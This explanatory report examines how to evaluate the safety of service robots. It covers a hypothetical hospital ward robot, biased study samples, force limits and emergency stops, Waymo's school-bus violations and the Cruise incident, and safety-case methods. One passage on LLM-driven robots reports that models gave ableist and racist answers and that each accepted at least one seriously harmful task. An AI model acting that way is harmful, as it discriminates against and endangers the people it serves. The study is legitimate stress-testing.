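*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction. Of the 270 that reported education, 239 had highly educated participants. Only 39 of the 827 directly reported whether participants had a disability. In 12 studies, researchers designing technology for disabled people recruited participants they described as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing.

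Research on trust has a similar bias. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in robots and other artificial agents, 22 of the 53 studies recruited participants through universities or schools. The evidence on gender is mixed. *15 Years of (Who)man Robot Interaction* found that men were overrepresented among the participants in 684 papers from the same conference, but the review of 827 studies found no significant difference between the numbers of men and women.

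In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rated their comfort as it approached at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. The higher speed is about that of a jogger. The volunteers' average age was under 26, and 20 of them already knew mobile robots. A hospital patient with a walking frame can't jump clear of a robot at that higher speed, and would probably rate their comfort very differently.

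Researchers can also remove people who move unusually when they clean their data. Agrawal and colleagues removed tracks faster than 2.7 m/s and tracks that looped or lingered, because they wanted to model people walking somewhere. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it would remove the track of a child running in circles around the robot. Most of the people they filmed were students and university staff, so there may have been few children even before the filtering.

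### Failures that researchers can't stage

Testers can't let a robot trap a patient's hand to study the failure, as they can when it drops a blanket. When Santjoko and colleagues moved from simulation to a physical robot, they measured its performance by driving it around virtual pedestrians. The policy trained among people who respond failed in 7 of 30 trials, but no one was at risk. Real people took part only in demonstrations, with instructions to yield or keep walking.

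Virtual reality lets a volunteer safely face a dangerous robot. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) cites evidence that people in virtual reality often behave much as they do in physical settings. However, 29 of the 33 studies it reviewed took place in laboratories, and in 15 the participants didn't interact with the robot at all. Another weakness was the missing sense of touch. A headset can show a robot arm coming too close, but it can't reproduce the push that makes someone stumble.

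Consent rules also affect who takes part. RoboCafé's customers had to accept recording before they could order, so the data include nobody who refused. On a ward, patients with dementia may be unable to consent, and they may also be among the least able to get out of the robot's way.

### Simulated people are poorly validated

Many simulators use the *social force model*, which treats a pedestrian as an object under several pushes and pulls:

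total force = pull towards destination + push from obstacles + push from other people

Agrawal and colleagues tested the model against their recorded tracks and found that its predicted positions were off by 1.12 metres on average. Adding a standard force pushing people away from the robot barely changed the error. Their own version, which learned the forces from data and included the pull of a person's companions, reduced it to 0.74 metres. In a narrow corridor, an error of that size can still be the difference between a comfortable pass and a collision.

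Even a model with a small average error in predicting people's positions might never simulate the few who walk up to the robot. Evaluators therefore also need to check how often simulated people avoid, ignore and approach the robot, and whether those shares change correctly when the robot behaves differently.

Santjoko and colleagues' adaptive policy relies on predicting who will respond to it. Its predictions were right 84.8 percent of the time in simulation, where each person either responds or doesn't. On real tracks from *PeRoI*, with a moving robot, the balanced accuracy was 73.0 percent. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people who respond and people who don't, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The team has not yet tested these predictions in a physical robot that acts on them.

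### Force, pressure and frailty

The ward robot will touch people both as part of its job and by accident. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. It allows a lasting squeeze of up to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face, and a brief contact of up to 280 newtons on the hand.

Testers need to measure pressure as well as force. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when it is spread over a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, but 200 newtons per square centimetre when it is concentrated on an edge of half a square centimetre.

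They can estimate the peak force by treating the body part as a spring. If the ward robot's arm hits a hand resting against a bed rail, and its motors stop pushing on contact, then:

peak force = v × √(m × k)

Here v is the arm's speed, m is its moving mass and k is the stiffness of the hand. If the moving mass is 4 kg and the hand has the specification's stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of 274 newtons, just within the limit for brief contact. At half the speed, the peak is 137 newtons. If the arm keeps pressing, the lower limit of 140 newtons applies.

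Testers check such estimates with a device that imitates part of the body. They match the stiffness of its spring and soft pad to a hand or a chest. A sensor behind the spring and pad measures force, and a thin film records pressure. Testers place the device wherever the robot could trap someone.

The device gives repeatable readings without hurting anyone, but it can't flinch or lose its balance. A push that is harmless to a patient's chest could still knock the patient over and break a hip. The pain limits also come from tests on healthy adults. Patients taking blood thinners may bruise at lower forces, and those with nerve damage may not feel that anything is wrong. The hospital would need medical advice on how much lower to set its own limits.

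### Distance and comfort

Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concentrated on physical safety, with less work on social and ethical questions. But people who are frightened of a robot may refuse to use it or take risks to avoid it, so an evaluation has to cover their experience too.

Separation distance is the easiest measure to start with. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) used the robot's own sensors to record the smallest distance to a pedestrian, the sideways distance, the robot's speed near pedestrians, and a form of time to collision. A hospital should add a camera separate from the robot, because the robot can't log its distance from someone it fails to detect.

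The camera can also show whether the robot or the pedestrian moved aside. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots on crowded streets, found that very few pedestrians looked down at a knee-high robot, which led to near-collisions and last-minute swerves. If a pedestrian has to jump aside to pass half a metre from the robot, judging by distance alone makes the robot look considerate.

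Time spent close to people can also be a misleading measure. In Wang and colleagues' Arena tests, the policy trained among social-force pedestrians spent 8.4 seconds per run within 1.2 metres of someone, compared with 10.6 seconds for the policy trained on recordings. But the first policy hit pedestrians in 39.4 percent of runs, compared with 13.8 percent for the second. Any contact ended the run, so a robot that crashed early had less time to spend near people.

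People's comfort around a robot depends on more than its distance from them. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists comfort as one of eight principles, along with others such as politeness and legibility (how easily people can tell what the robot is going to do). In *Look Further* (2026), 42 people rated a delivery robot in a residential hallway. They found it safer, smoother and more polite when it changed lanes well ahead of them than when it slowed down, stopped or dodged at close range. These ratings suggest that stopping is not always the most reassuring thing a robot can do.

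People concentrating on a job may react differently from people watching a robot. In *Software-hardware Integration and Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation*, Okunevich, Hilaire and colleagues (2022) therefore had participants carry three boxes across a small room while a robot drove beside them or across their path. The participants then rated their acceptance of its behaviour from 1 to 5. Their answers correlated with a longer standard questionnaire, so a hospital could ask busy staff this one question after every shift. But the robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, and people can accept a robot that is unsafe in ways they haven't noticed.

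### Workload and justified trust

Measuring the time staff spend helping a robot leaves out the effort of watching it. A nurse may never touch the ward robot but still keep glancing at it while preparing medicines. Evaluators can use a standard questionnaire, such as the NASA Task Load Index, to ask staff about mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They can also check whether nurses make more mistakes in their other work when the robot is around.

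Alerts are one source of workload. In the museum study, one participant received 47 obstacle alerts during about an hour of walking in the third week, and she acted on 57 percent of them. Some situations set off several alerts, so the count overstates the number of obstacles, but she still had to listen to each alert and decide what to do.

Trust is useful only if it matches how reliable the robot is, so a hospital benefits from more trust only when the robot deserves it. However, the test methods and guidelines planned in NIST's *Performance of Human-Robot Interaction*, a research project on robots in manufacturing, include encouraging operators to trust robots.

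Suppose the ward robot announces that a patient has a firm grip before it lets go of a cup, and 90 of its 100 announcements are right. One nurse always lets it release the cup, and ten cups fall. A second nurse steps in on nine of the ten wrong announcements and five of the right ones, so she relies on the robot 86 times and one cup falls. A third also relies on it 86 times but chooses those times at random, and on average between eight and nine cups fall.

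The second and third nurses rely on the robot equally often, so the important difference between them doesn't appear in the overall figure. Evaluators should record reliance separately for cases where the robot is right and cases where it is wrong. Hata and colleagues' percentages show that some users came to rely on the robot more, but not whether relying on it was the better choice each time.

### Results for each group of users

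An average can hide a group that the robot serves badly. Suppose 10 percent of patients use walking frames. If handovers succeed 77 percent of the time with these patients and 97 percent with everyone else, the overall success rate is still 95 percent. The hospital should report success, injury, waiting time and comfort for each group, and recruit enough people from each. If the robot had no failures with ten patients who use walking frames, that would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent for that group.

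Robots that use language models can also treat people differently depending on how those people are described. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) gave language models personal characteristics of people a robot might deal with and compared the answers. These characteristics strongly influenced the answers, particularly in ableist and racist ways. Religion affected answers about security and how close the robot should come, and gender affected predictions about cleanliness. In a separate test, every model accepted at least one seriously harmful task or rated it as feasible.

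Those models are now old, and the tests examined their answers rather than a robot's movements, but the method is still useful. A hospital could give the ward robot the same request in the same mock room many times, changing only the patient's stated nationality, religion or disability. It could then compare how often the robot refuses, how long it takes and how close it comes to the patient.

Testers can't change a person's skin colour or age as easily as they can change a word in a record. Two volunteers who differ in skin colour or age also differ in height, voice and movement, so testers need many people from each group to find out whether the robot's cameras and microphones work equally well for everyone.

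### When stopping the robot is dangerous

On an ordinary robot arm, an emergency stop cuts power to the motors and brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting power can make it fall. Mint reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds, and quotes a safety engineer who warns that one could crush a person if it lost power.

Neura Robotics' humanoid, 4NE1, weighs 80 kg. If its centre of mass drops 70 cm, the fall releases about 80 × 9.8 × 0.7 = 550 joules. A 4 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s has half a joule of kinetic energy. A robot that meets every limit for contact with its arm could still cause a fatal injury by falling. If the stop button is on the robot's body, the person who presses it is standing where the robot may land.

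Testers should cut the power when the robot is standing, walking, turning, and reaching over a bed while holding a load. They should record where it lands and measure the forces on a dummy. They should also test a flat battery and a failed joint, because these failures happen without anyone pressing a stop button.

Makers have proposed several solutions, but an international standard on the problem isn't due until mid-2028. Neura's founder says 4NE1 tries to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That should keep the landing area small, but it wouldn't protect a patient leaning on the robot. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it. Its co-founder says the robot will not fall, but a hospital should still test it on a ramp with its arms stretched out and the heaviest permitted load.

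Another option is for the robot to kneel before the power goes off. This takes time and requires working motors and balance software. A person may be pressing the button because one of these has failed.

### What the remedies leave out

Actors can make rare encounters happen on demand. In the museum study, experimenters blocked the path and moved only when the user or the robot asked. During the first week, ordinary visitors and obstacles caused 34 of the 67 alerts but only four of the occasions when a participant got stuck or decided to intervene, so the researchers would have had little to analyse without the staged scenes. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) includes a scripted "curious person" who follows the robot and gets in its way, behaviour that ordinary corridor tests would rarely produce.

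An actor can imitate a confused patient's route but not the patient's reflexes or fear. Actors also know they are in a test. And because the testers decide how often each scene occurs, the results don't show how often the robot would fail in deployment.

Long stays let evaluators observe habits, returning users and unscripted situations. Hata and colleagues describe the right duration as an open question, and one of their participants was still changing his behaviour sharply in the third week. Even a long stay can be too short to measure serious harm. If none of RoboCafé's 148 orders had caused an injury, the 3/n rule would still have ruled out only injury rates above about 2 percent per order.

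Interactive models of people are much cheaper, and testers can use them to try thousands of dangerous encounters. They should run every policy against several kinds of simulated people and report the worst result as well as the average. In Santjoko and colleagues' tests, the policy trained among people who respond to the robot would average a 79 percent success rate over the two crowds, despite a 40 percent collision rate among people who ignore it. But the models can contain only reactions that somebody has programmed or recorded, and the datasets researchers use most include little data on children or patients around moving robots. Before trusting a model, a hospital should check whether it predicts how people on its own wards react to a change in the robot's behaviour.

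Intended users can help set the criteria before the trials start. Patients, for example, can say whether they would rather wait or have the robot squeeze past. Their views may change with experience, as they did for the museum visitor who began by speaking for himself and within a week let the robot do all the asking. The hospital should therefore ask again after people have been around the robot for a while.

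The hospital should also ask people who never chose to use the robot. Researchers who followed delivery robots on city streets met sanitation workers, leaflet distributors and elderly people collecting recyclables, who have to share the pavement with the robots whether or not they order anything. On the ward, the people in this position are cleaners, porters and visitors. They can tell the hospital what gets in their way, but neither they nor the patients can judge from experience how often a robot will cause a rare injury.

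## What have deployed robots revealed that earlier tests missed?

Robots in daily service encounter situations that their test plans didn't include. The best evidence of this comes from robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. In the US, their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has published the most data.

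### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. According to Waymo, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were also involved in 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

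Waymo's improvement over human drivers depends on the type of crash. At the human rate, there would have been 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the human rate predicts 169, and Waymo had 88. Better driving does less to prevent rear-end crashes because the driver behind may be the one who makes the mistake.

To build the human baseline, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of how far people drove in the same areas. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the robotaxis used, and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis drive most, since some have more crashes than others. For injury crashes, they also correct for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56,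 and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, to compare liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison from federal crash reports. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the institute's researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

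| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo paper, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with an injury |
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer with an injury |
| Waymo website, 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |

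These four comparisons use many of the same miles and crashes, so they don't independently confirm one another. The IIHS result is based on 64 driverless crashes, and given the random variation in a count of that size, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 75 percent. The result also varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

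Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the average human driver does. Waymo's total mileage is also close to the 275 million miles without a death in the RAND calculation, but its figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a separate death rate.

### The school buses in Austin

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its hinged stop sign extended. In September 2025, a self-driving Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus and drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

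The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. A district police officer said that none of the bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) reports that the cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymos between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, including one while a student was still in the road.

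On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. The lawyers counted 1.5 violations a week in their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble around school buses before the update. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

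A test could miss this mistake because the feature and the new prediction method might each look fine on their own. The car would also have passed a test that ended as soon as it stopped for the bus, because the mistake came afterwards. To catch it, testers would have had to rerun long encounters with school buses on every new release.

Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December, the company decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. None of them had hit anyone because of the fault.

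### What the crash average left out

A robot can be much safer than people on average and still be bad at something that people rightly care about. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo, when asked about the investigation, pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. The reduction is real, but it is almost no evidence of how safely the cars drive around school buses. If each of 24 illegal passes had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, together they would add an expected 0.024 crashes to the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record.

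NHTSA (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the injuries were minor. The collision counts against Waymo even if a careful human driver would also have hit the child, while the passes in Austin don't count.

Human drivers pass school buses illegally too. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At 1.5 illegal passes a week, Waymo's cars would add 54 over a 36-week school year, or less than 1 percent of the total. To tell whether that is a lot, investigators need to know how often the cars meet a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

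A fleet also repeats mistakes in a way that people don't. A district police official told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "The Waymos were not learning". Waymo paid each ticket on time while its cars kept passing buses. A fleet's behaviour changes only when engineers change its software, though a good correction then reaches every car.

### Did the update work?

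Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the fix had failed. But Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, and all 19 violations happened by the 14th, so some or all of the five may have involved cars running the old version.

The later violations are harder to explain that way. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24, five more than before. Allowing for holidays, those five took place over five or six school weeks, in which the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Even if the rate hadn't changed, chance would produce five or fewer nearly one time in five, so the Austin figures can't show whether the update helped.

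The update also targeted only one cause. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the behaviour in the recall, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, so at least seven of Austin's either had another cause or hadn't yet been matched to this one.

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours, Ekbatani reports, and two or three more violations followed. If each encounter took three minutes, two cars could have completed 160 encounters. By the 3/n rule, 160 encounters without a violation would rule out a failure rate above about 2 percent, but a fleet that meets thousands of buses can break the law every week at a far lower rate. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that might make the system calculate that it is blocking somebody.

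To test the correction convincingly, testers would first need to make the old software fail, then run the new version through the same encounters. If the old version never failed in the parking lot, the new version's success there would be little evidence that the correction worked. Testers would also need to check that the correction hadn't caused a new problem, such as cars remaining stopped after the bus has gone.

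On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then, and the period afterwards was much longer, so this doesn't prove that the update was useless. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

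### The remote assistant's answer

One of the later violations followed a remote assistant's mistake, rather than a car misjudging whether it was in the way. At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

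A test of the driving software alone would have scored the stop as correct, because the car made its mistake only after it requested help. Better software might have made the same mistake after the same answer. The car's decision to pass the bus also depended on the assistant, the question, the video on the assistant's screen and the rule that let the car act on the reply.

Even careful assistants can make enough mistakes to matter. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses, asks for help with 500 of them, and gets a wrong "no" to 2 percent of those requests. That would lead to ten illegal passes even if the software made no mistakes of its own. To measure the assistants' error rate, testers could mix recorded scenes with known answers into ordinary requests. They should use the screens, time pressure and workload of a normal shift, and include scenes with glare or a partly hidden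 stop arm.

They could also limit the effect of a wrong answer, for example by requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes a stopped bus, though the car would then wait longer. NHTSA asked Waymo in December for the criteria by which a car or an assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus, five weeks before the assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

The ward robot would have the same weakness if it asked a remote assistant whether a patient was holding a cup firmly, because a mistake by the assistant could burn the patient just as badly as one by the robot.

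### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's software could also let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) reports that the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim measure, and that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

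Narrowing the operational design domain can be a sensible stopgap, but it needs testing as much as new software does. A rule against driving in heavy rain, for example, won't keep a car out of a flooded underpass after the rain has stopped.

Waymo added California freeways to its robotaxi service in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. NHTSA says the software could let a car enter a closed zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

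On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

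Waymo's crash comparison could not have warned of the construction-zone incident, because its human baseline covers only surface streets. The incident also shows why failures in a fleet tend to come in groups. Cars running the same software are likely to respond alike to confusing cones, while human drivers might respond differently from one another. In estimating a failure rate, the three cars' entries into the zone are therefore closer to one observation than to three.

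### Cruise in 2023

In an earlier case, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor collision, and a vehicle that did so would probably have passed a test with another car or a plastic barrier. In this case, a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger caused the injury, much as cutting a humanoid's power can make it fall. Tests of emergency behaviour therefore have to cover a person on the ground or under the vehicle, which evaluators can simulate with a dummy.

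Cruise's average crash rate had also looked bad. Over about three-quarters of a million driverless miles in San Francisco, its cars crashed much more often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cruise lost its California permits to deploy robotaxis and to test them without a driver, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

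### Comparing Tesla with Waymo

Buyers and regulators can't yet use public figures to rank robotaxi companies by crash rate. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, but it could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company published its driverless mileage for the study period.

Tesla has since reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that distance would produce about two injury crashes, with a 12 percent chance of none. By the 3/n rule, Tesla's true rate could be as high as 0.96 per million miles, which is above Waymo's. Tesla would need about 4.5 million injury-free miles to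 show that its rate was lower.

Tesla's crash count and mileage don't cover the same cars either. NHTSA's file on automated driving systems has 43 reports for Tesla's robotaxis, including cars with a safety monitor on board, but the 3.11 million miles exclude those cars. Dividing the two gives almost 14 crashes per million miles, which is meaningless because of this mismatch. A monitor can also prevent a crash, in which case the software's mistake never appears in the file.

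The roads differ as well. Tesla limits its robotaxi rides to slow streets and parking lots in small areas, and the median speed just before its reported crashes was 1 mph. In two of the purpose-built Cybercab's four crashes in driverless service, another vehicle hit it while it was stopped. A fair comparison would need a human baseline for the streets Tesla uses, like the one Waymo built for its own streets.

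Tesla also runs Cybercabs with steering wheels and human test drivers, and reports their crashes in a separate federal file for driver-assistance systems. That file has four Cybercab crashes from September 2026. Two caused minor injuries, one of which led to a hospital visit, and a third happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla redacted its written accounts of all four. The driverless record omits these injuries, although they happened during development of the same vehicle.

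The reporting rules also changed in 2025, so a robotaxi that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot no longer counts as a crash. Total crash counts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, and most of Tesla's driverless service came after it.

When mileage data is missing, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that vehicles have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports. An unusually large share of single-vehicle crashes could point engineers to a weakness in a company's cars. But a company that halved every type of crash would have the same mix as before, so this method can't show which fleet is safest.

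### Public shows, pavements and warehouses

For other kinds of robot, outsiders know about failures mostly because somebody filmed them. In March 2026, a dancing Unitree humanoid moved towards the audience at a stage show in China's Shaanxi province. Its arm hit a boy in the face as he tried to get out of the way, according to Origo's *Megvadult robot rontott a tömegbe, videón a durva jelenet* (2026). In June, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

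If the engineers were right, the robot would have passed a test that checked only the quality of its movements. The missing test would have checked whether a child could get within the robot's reach while it moved. Organisers could run that test cheaply with a child-sized dummy, or make it unnecessary by placing a barrier beyond the robot's longest kick and the area where it would probably land if it fell.

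Two videos aren't enough to estimate how dangerous such shows are, because nobody publishes how many shows there were or how close the audience stood. A robot that knocks someone over in a back corridor is also much less likely to make the news than one that does it on stage. The videos show that such failures are possible, but the absence of videos from hospitals or homes is only weak evidence that robots are safe there.

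Data on pavement delivery robots has a similar gap, because a company's total of completed deliveries leaves out near-collisions with pedestrians. In US warehouses, employers must report a worker's death, hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye to the federal workplace regulator. Those reports leave out near misses and the robots' operating hours, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. Nothing like NHTSA's crash-reporting order appears to cover robots that work indoors or on pavements.

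A hospital considering buying the ward robot would therefore depend largely on the manufacturer to learn what had gone wrong elsewhere. It could agree to buy the robot only if it sees incident reports from every other hospital that uses it, with the software version and the number of deliveries at each. It should also keep its own record of what the robot does, just as the school buses' own cameras recorded the illegal passes in Austin.

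## How does the evidence become a decision to deploy?

When deciding whether to deploy the ward robot, the hospital may have a success rate from the mock ward, results from thousands of simulated handovers, force measurements, a list of known failures and incident reports from other hospitals. No formula combines these into one score. A safety case links each piece of evidence to a particular claim, so reviewers can see what supports the decision and what would overturn it.

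### Claims, evidence and defeaters

According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), safety cases spread after industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. To build one, engineers start with a claim, such as "the ward robot is acceptably safe for handing blankets and drinks to adult patients", and define its terms. They then argue that they have found every hazard and reduced each one enough. They keep breaking claims into smaller ones until a measurement, test or record can directly support each one.

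The argument is never a proof, because new information can undermine it. A valid objection is called a *defeater*. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when the robot scalds a patient. Others break the link between the claim and its evidence. For example, if all the volunteers in the mock ward had steady hands, the trials don't show whether the robot is safe for patients with tremors.

| Claim about the ward robot | Evidence | Possible defeater |
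|---|---|---|
| The arm can't press hard enough to injure a hand | Force and pressure measurements | Some patients bruise below the limits |
| The robot releases a cup only into a firm grip | Handovers in the mock ward | No volunteer had a tremor |
| The robot stays on its own ward | Map limits and staff training | Logs show trips to other wards |
| The list of hazards is complete | Review by nurses and engineers | An injury of a kind not on the list |

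Hawkins wants developers to look for defeaters every time they break down a claim, while they can still change the design. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard list contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When the engineers challenge the list, they find that it omits the allergic reactions that earlier pumps caused. They add that hazard, document how they compiled the list and give users a way to report anything still missing.

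### UL 4600 and the York methods

UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. Its 281 pages concentrate on the quality of the argument, and Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* says it "is not a test". The standard lists topics for developers to consider, but its scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, says that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements may not be sufficient. According to UL, the third edition, from 2023, added requirements for behaviour after an incident. Cruise's robotaxi failed in this respect when it tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath.

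*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, gives a more detailed method for a single machine-learning component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians there. Developers can't train or test a network on that wording, so they translate it into a requirement that the boxes the network draws around pedestrians be no more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.

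AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to robots that learn by trial and error. These robots have no fixed data set to inspect, so the developers write plans for training and internal testing, and an independent team writes the plan for verification. The requirements apply to whole journeys because a single movement is seldom safe or unsafe by itself. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60 percent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones.

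*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a companion to AMLAS, covers the whole system and its surroundings. For the ward robot, that would include the nurses, the doors and the remote assistants. But AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so even a hospital that followed it perfectly would still have to decide how many injuries to accept.

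### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software. Several measure performance, including predicted collision rates compared with human drivers, obedience to traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Others cover process, including whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and whether the company can spot new problems in the field. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

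The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can limit the fleet's total mileage, allow more miles in some cities than others, exclude conditions such as dense fog, and send the software to a few cars first.

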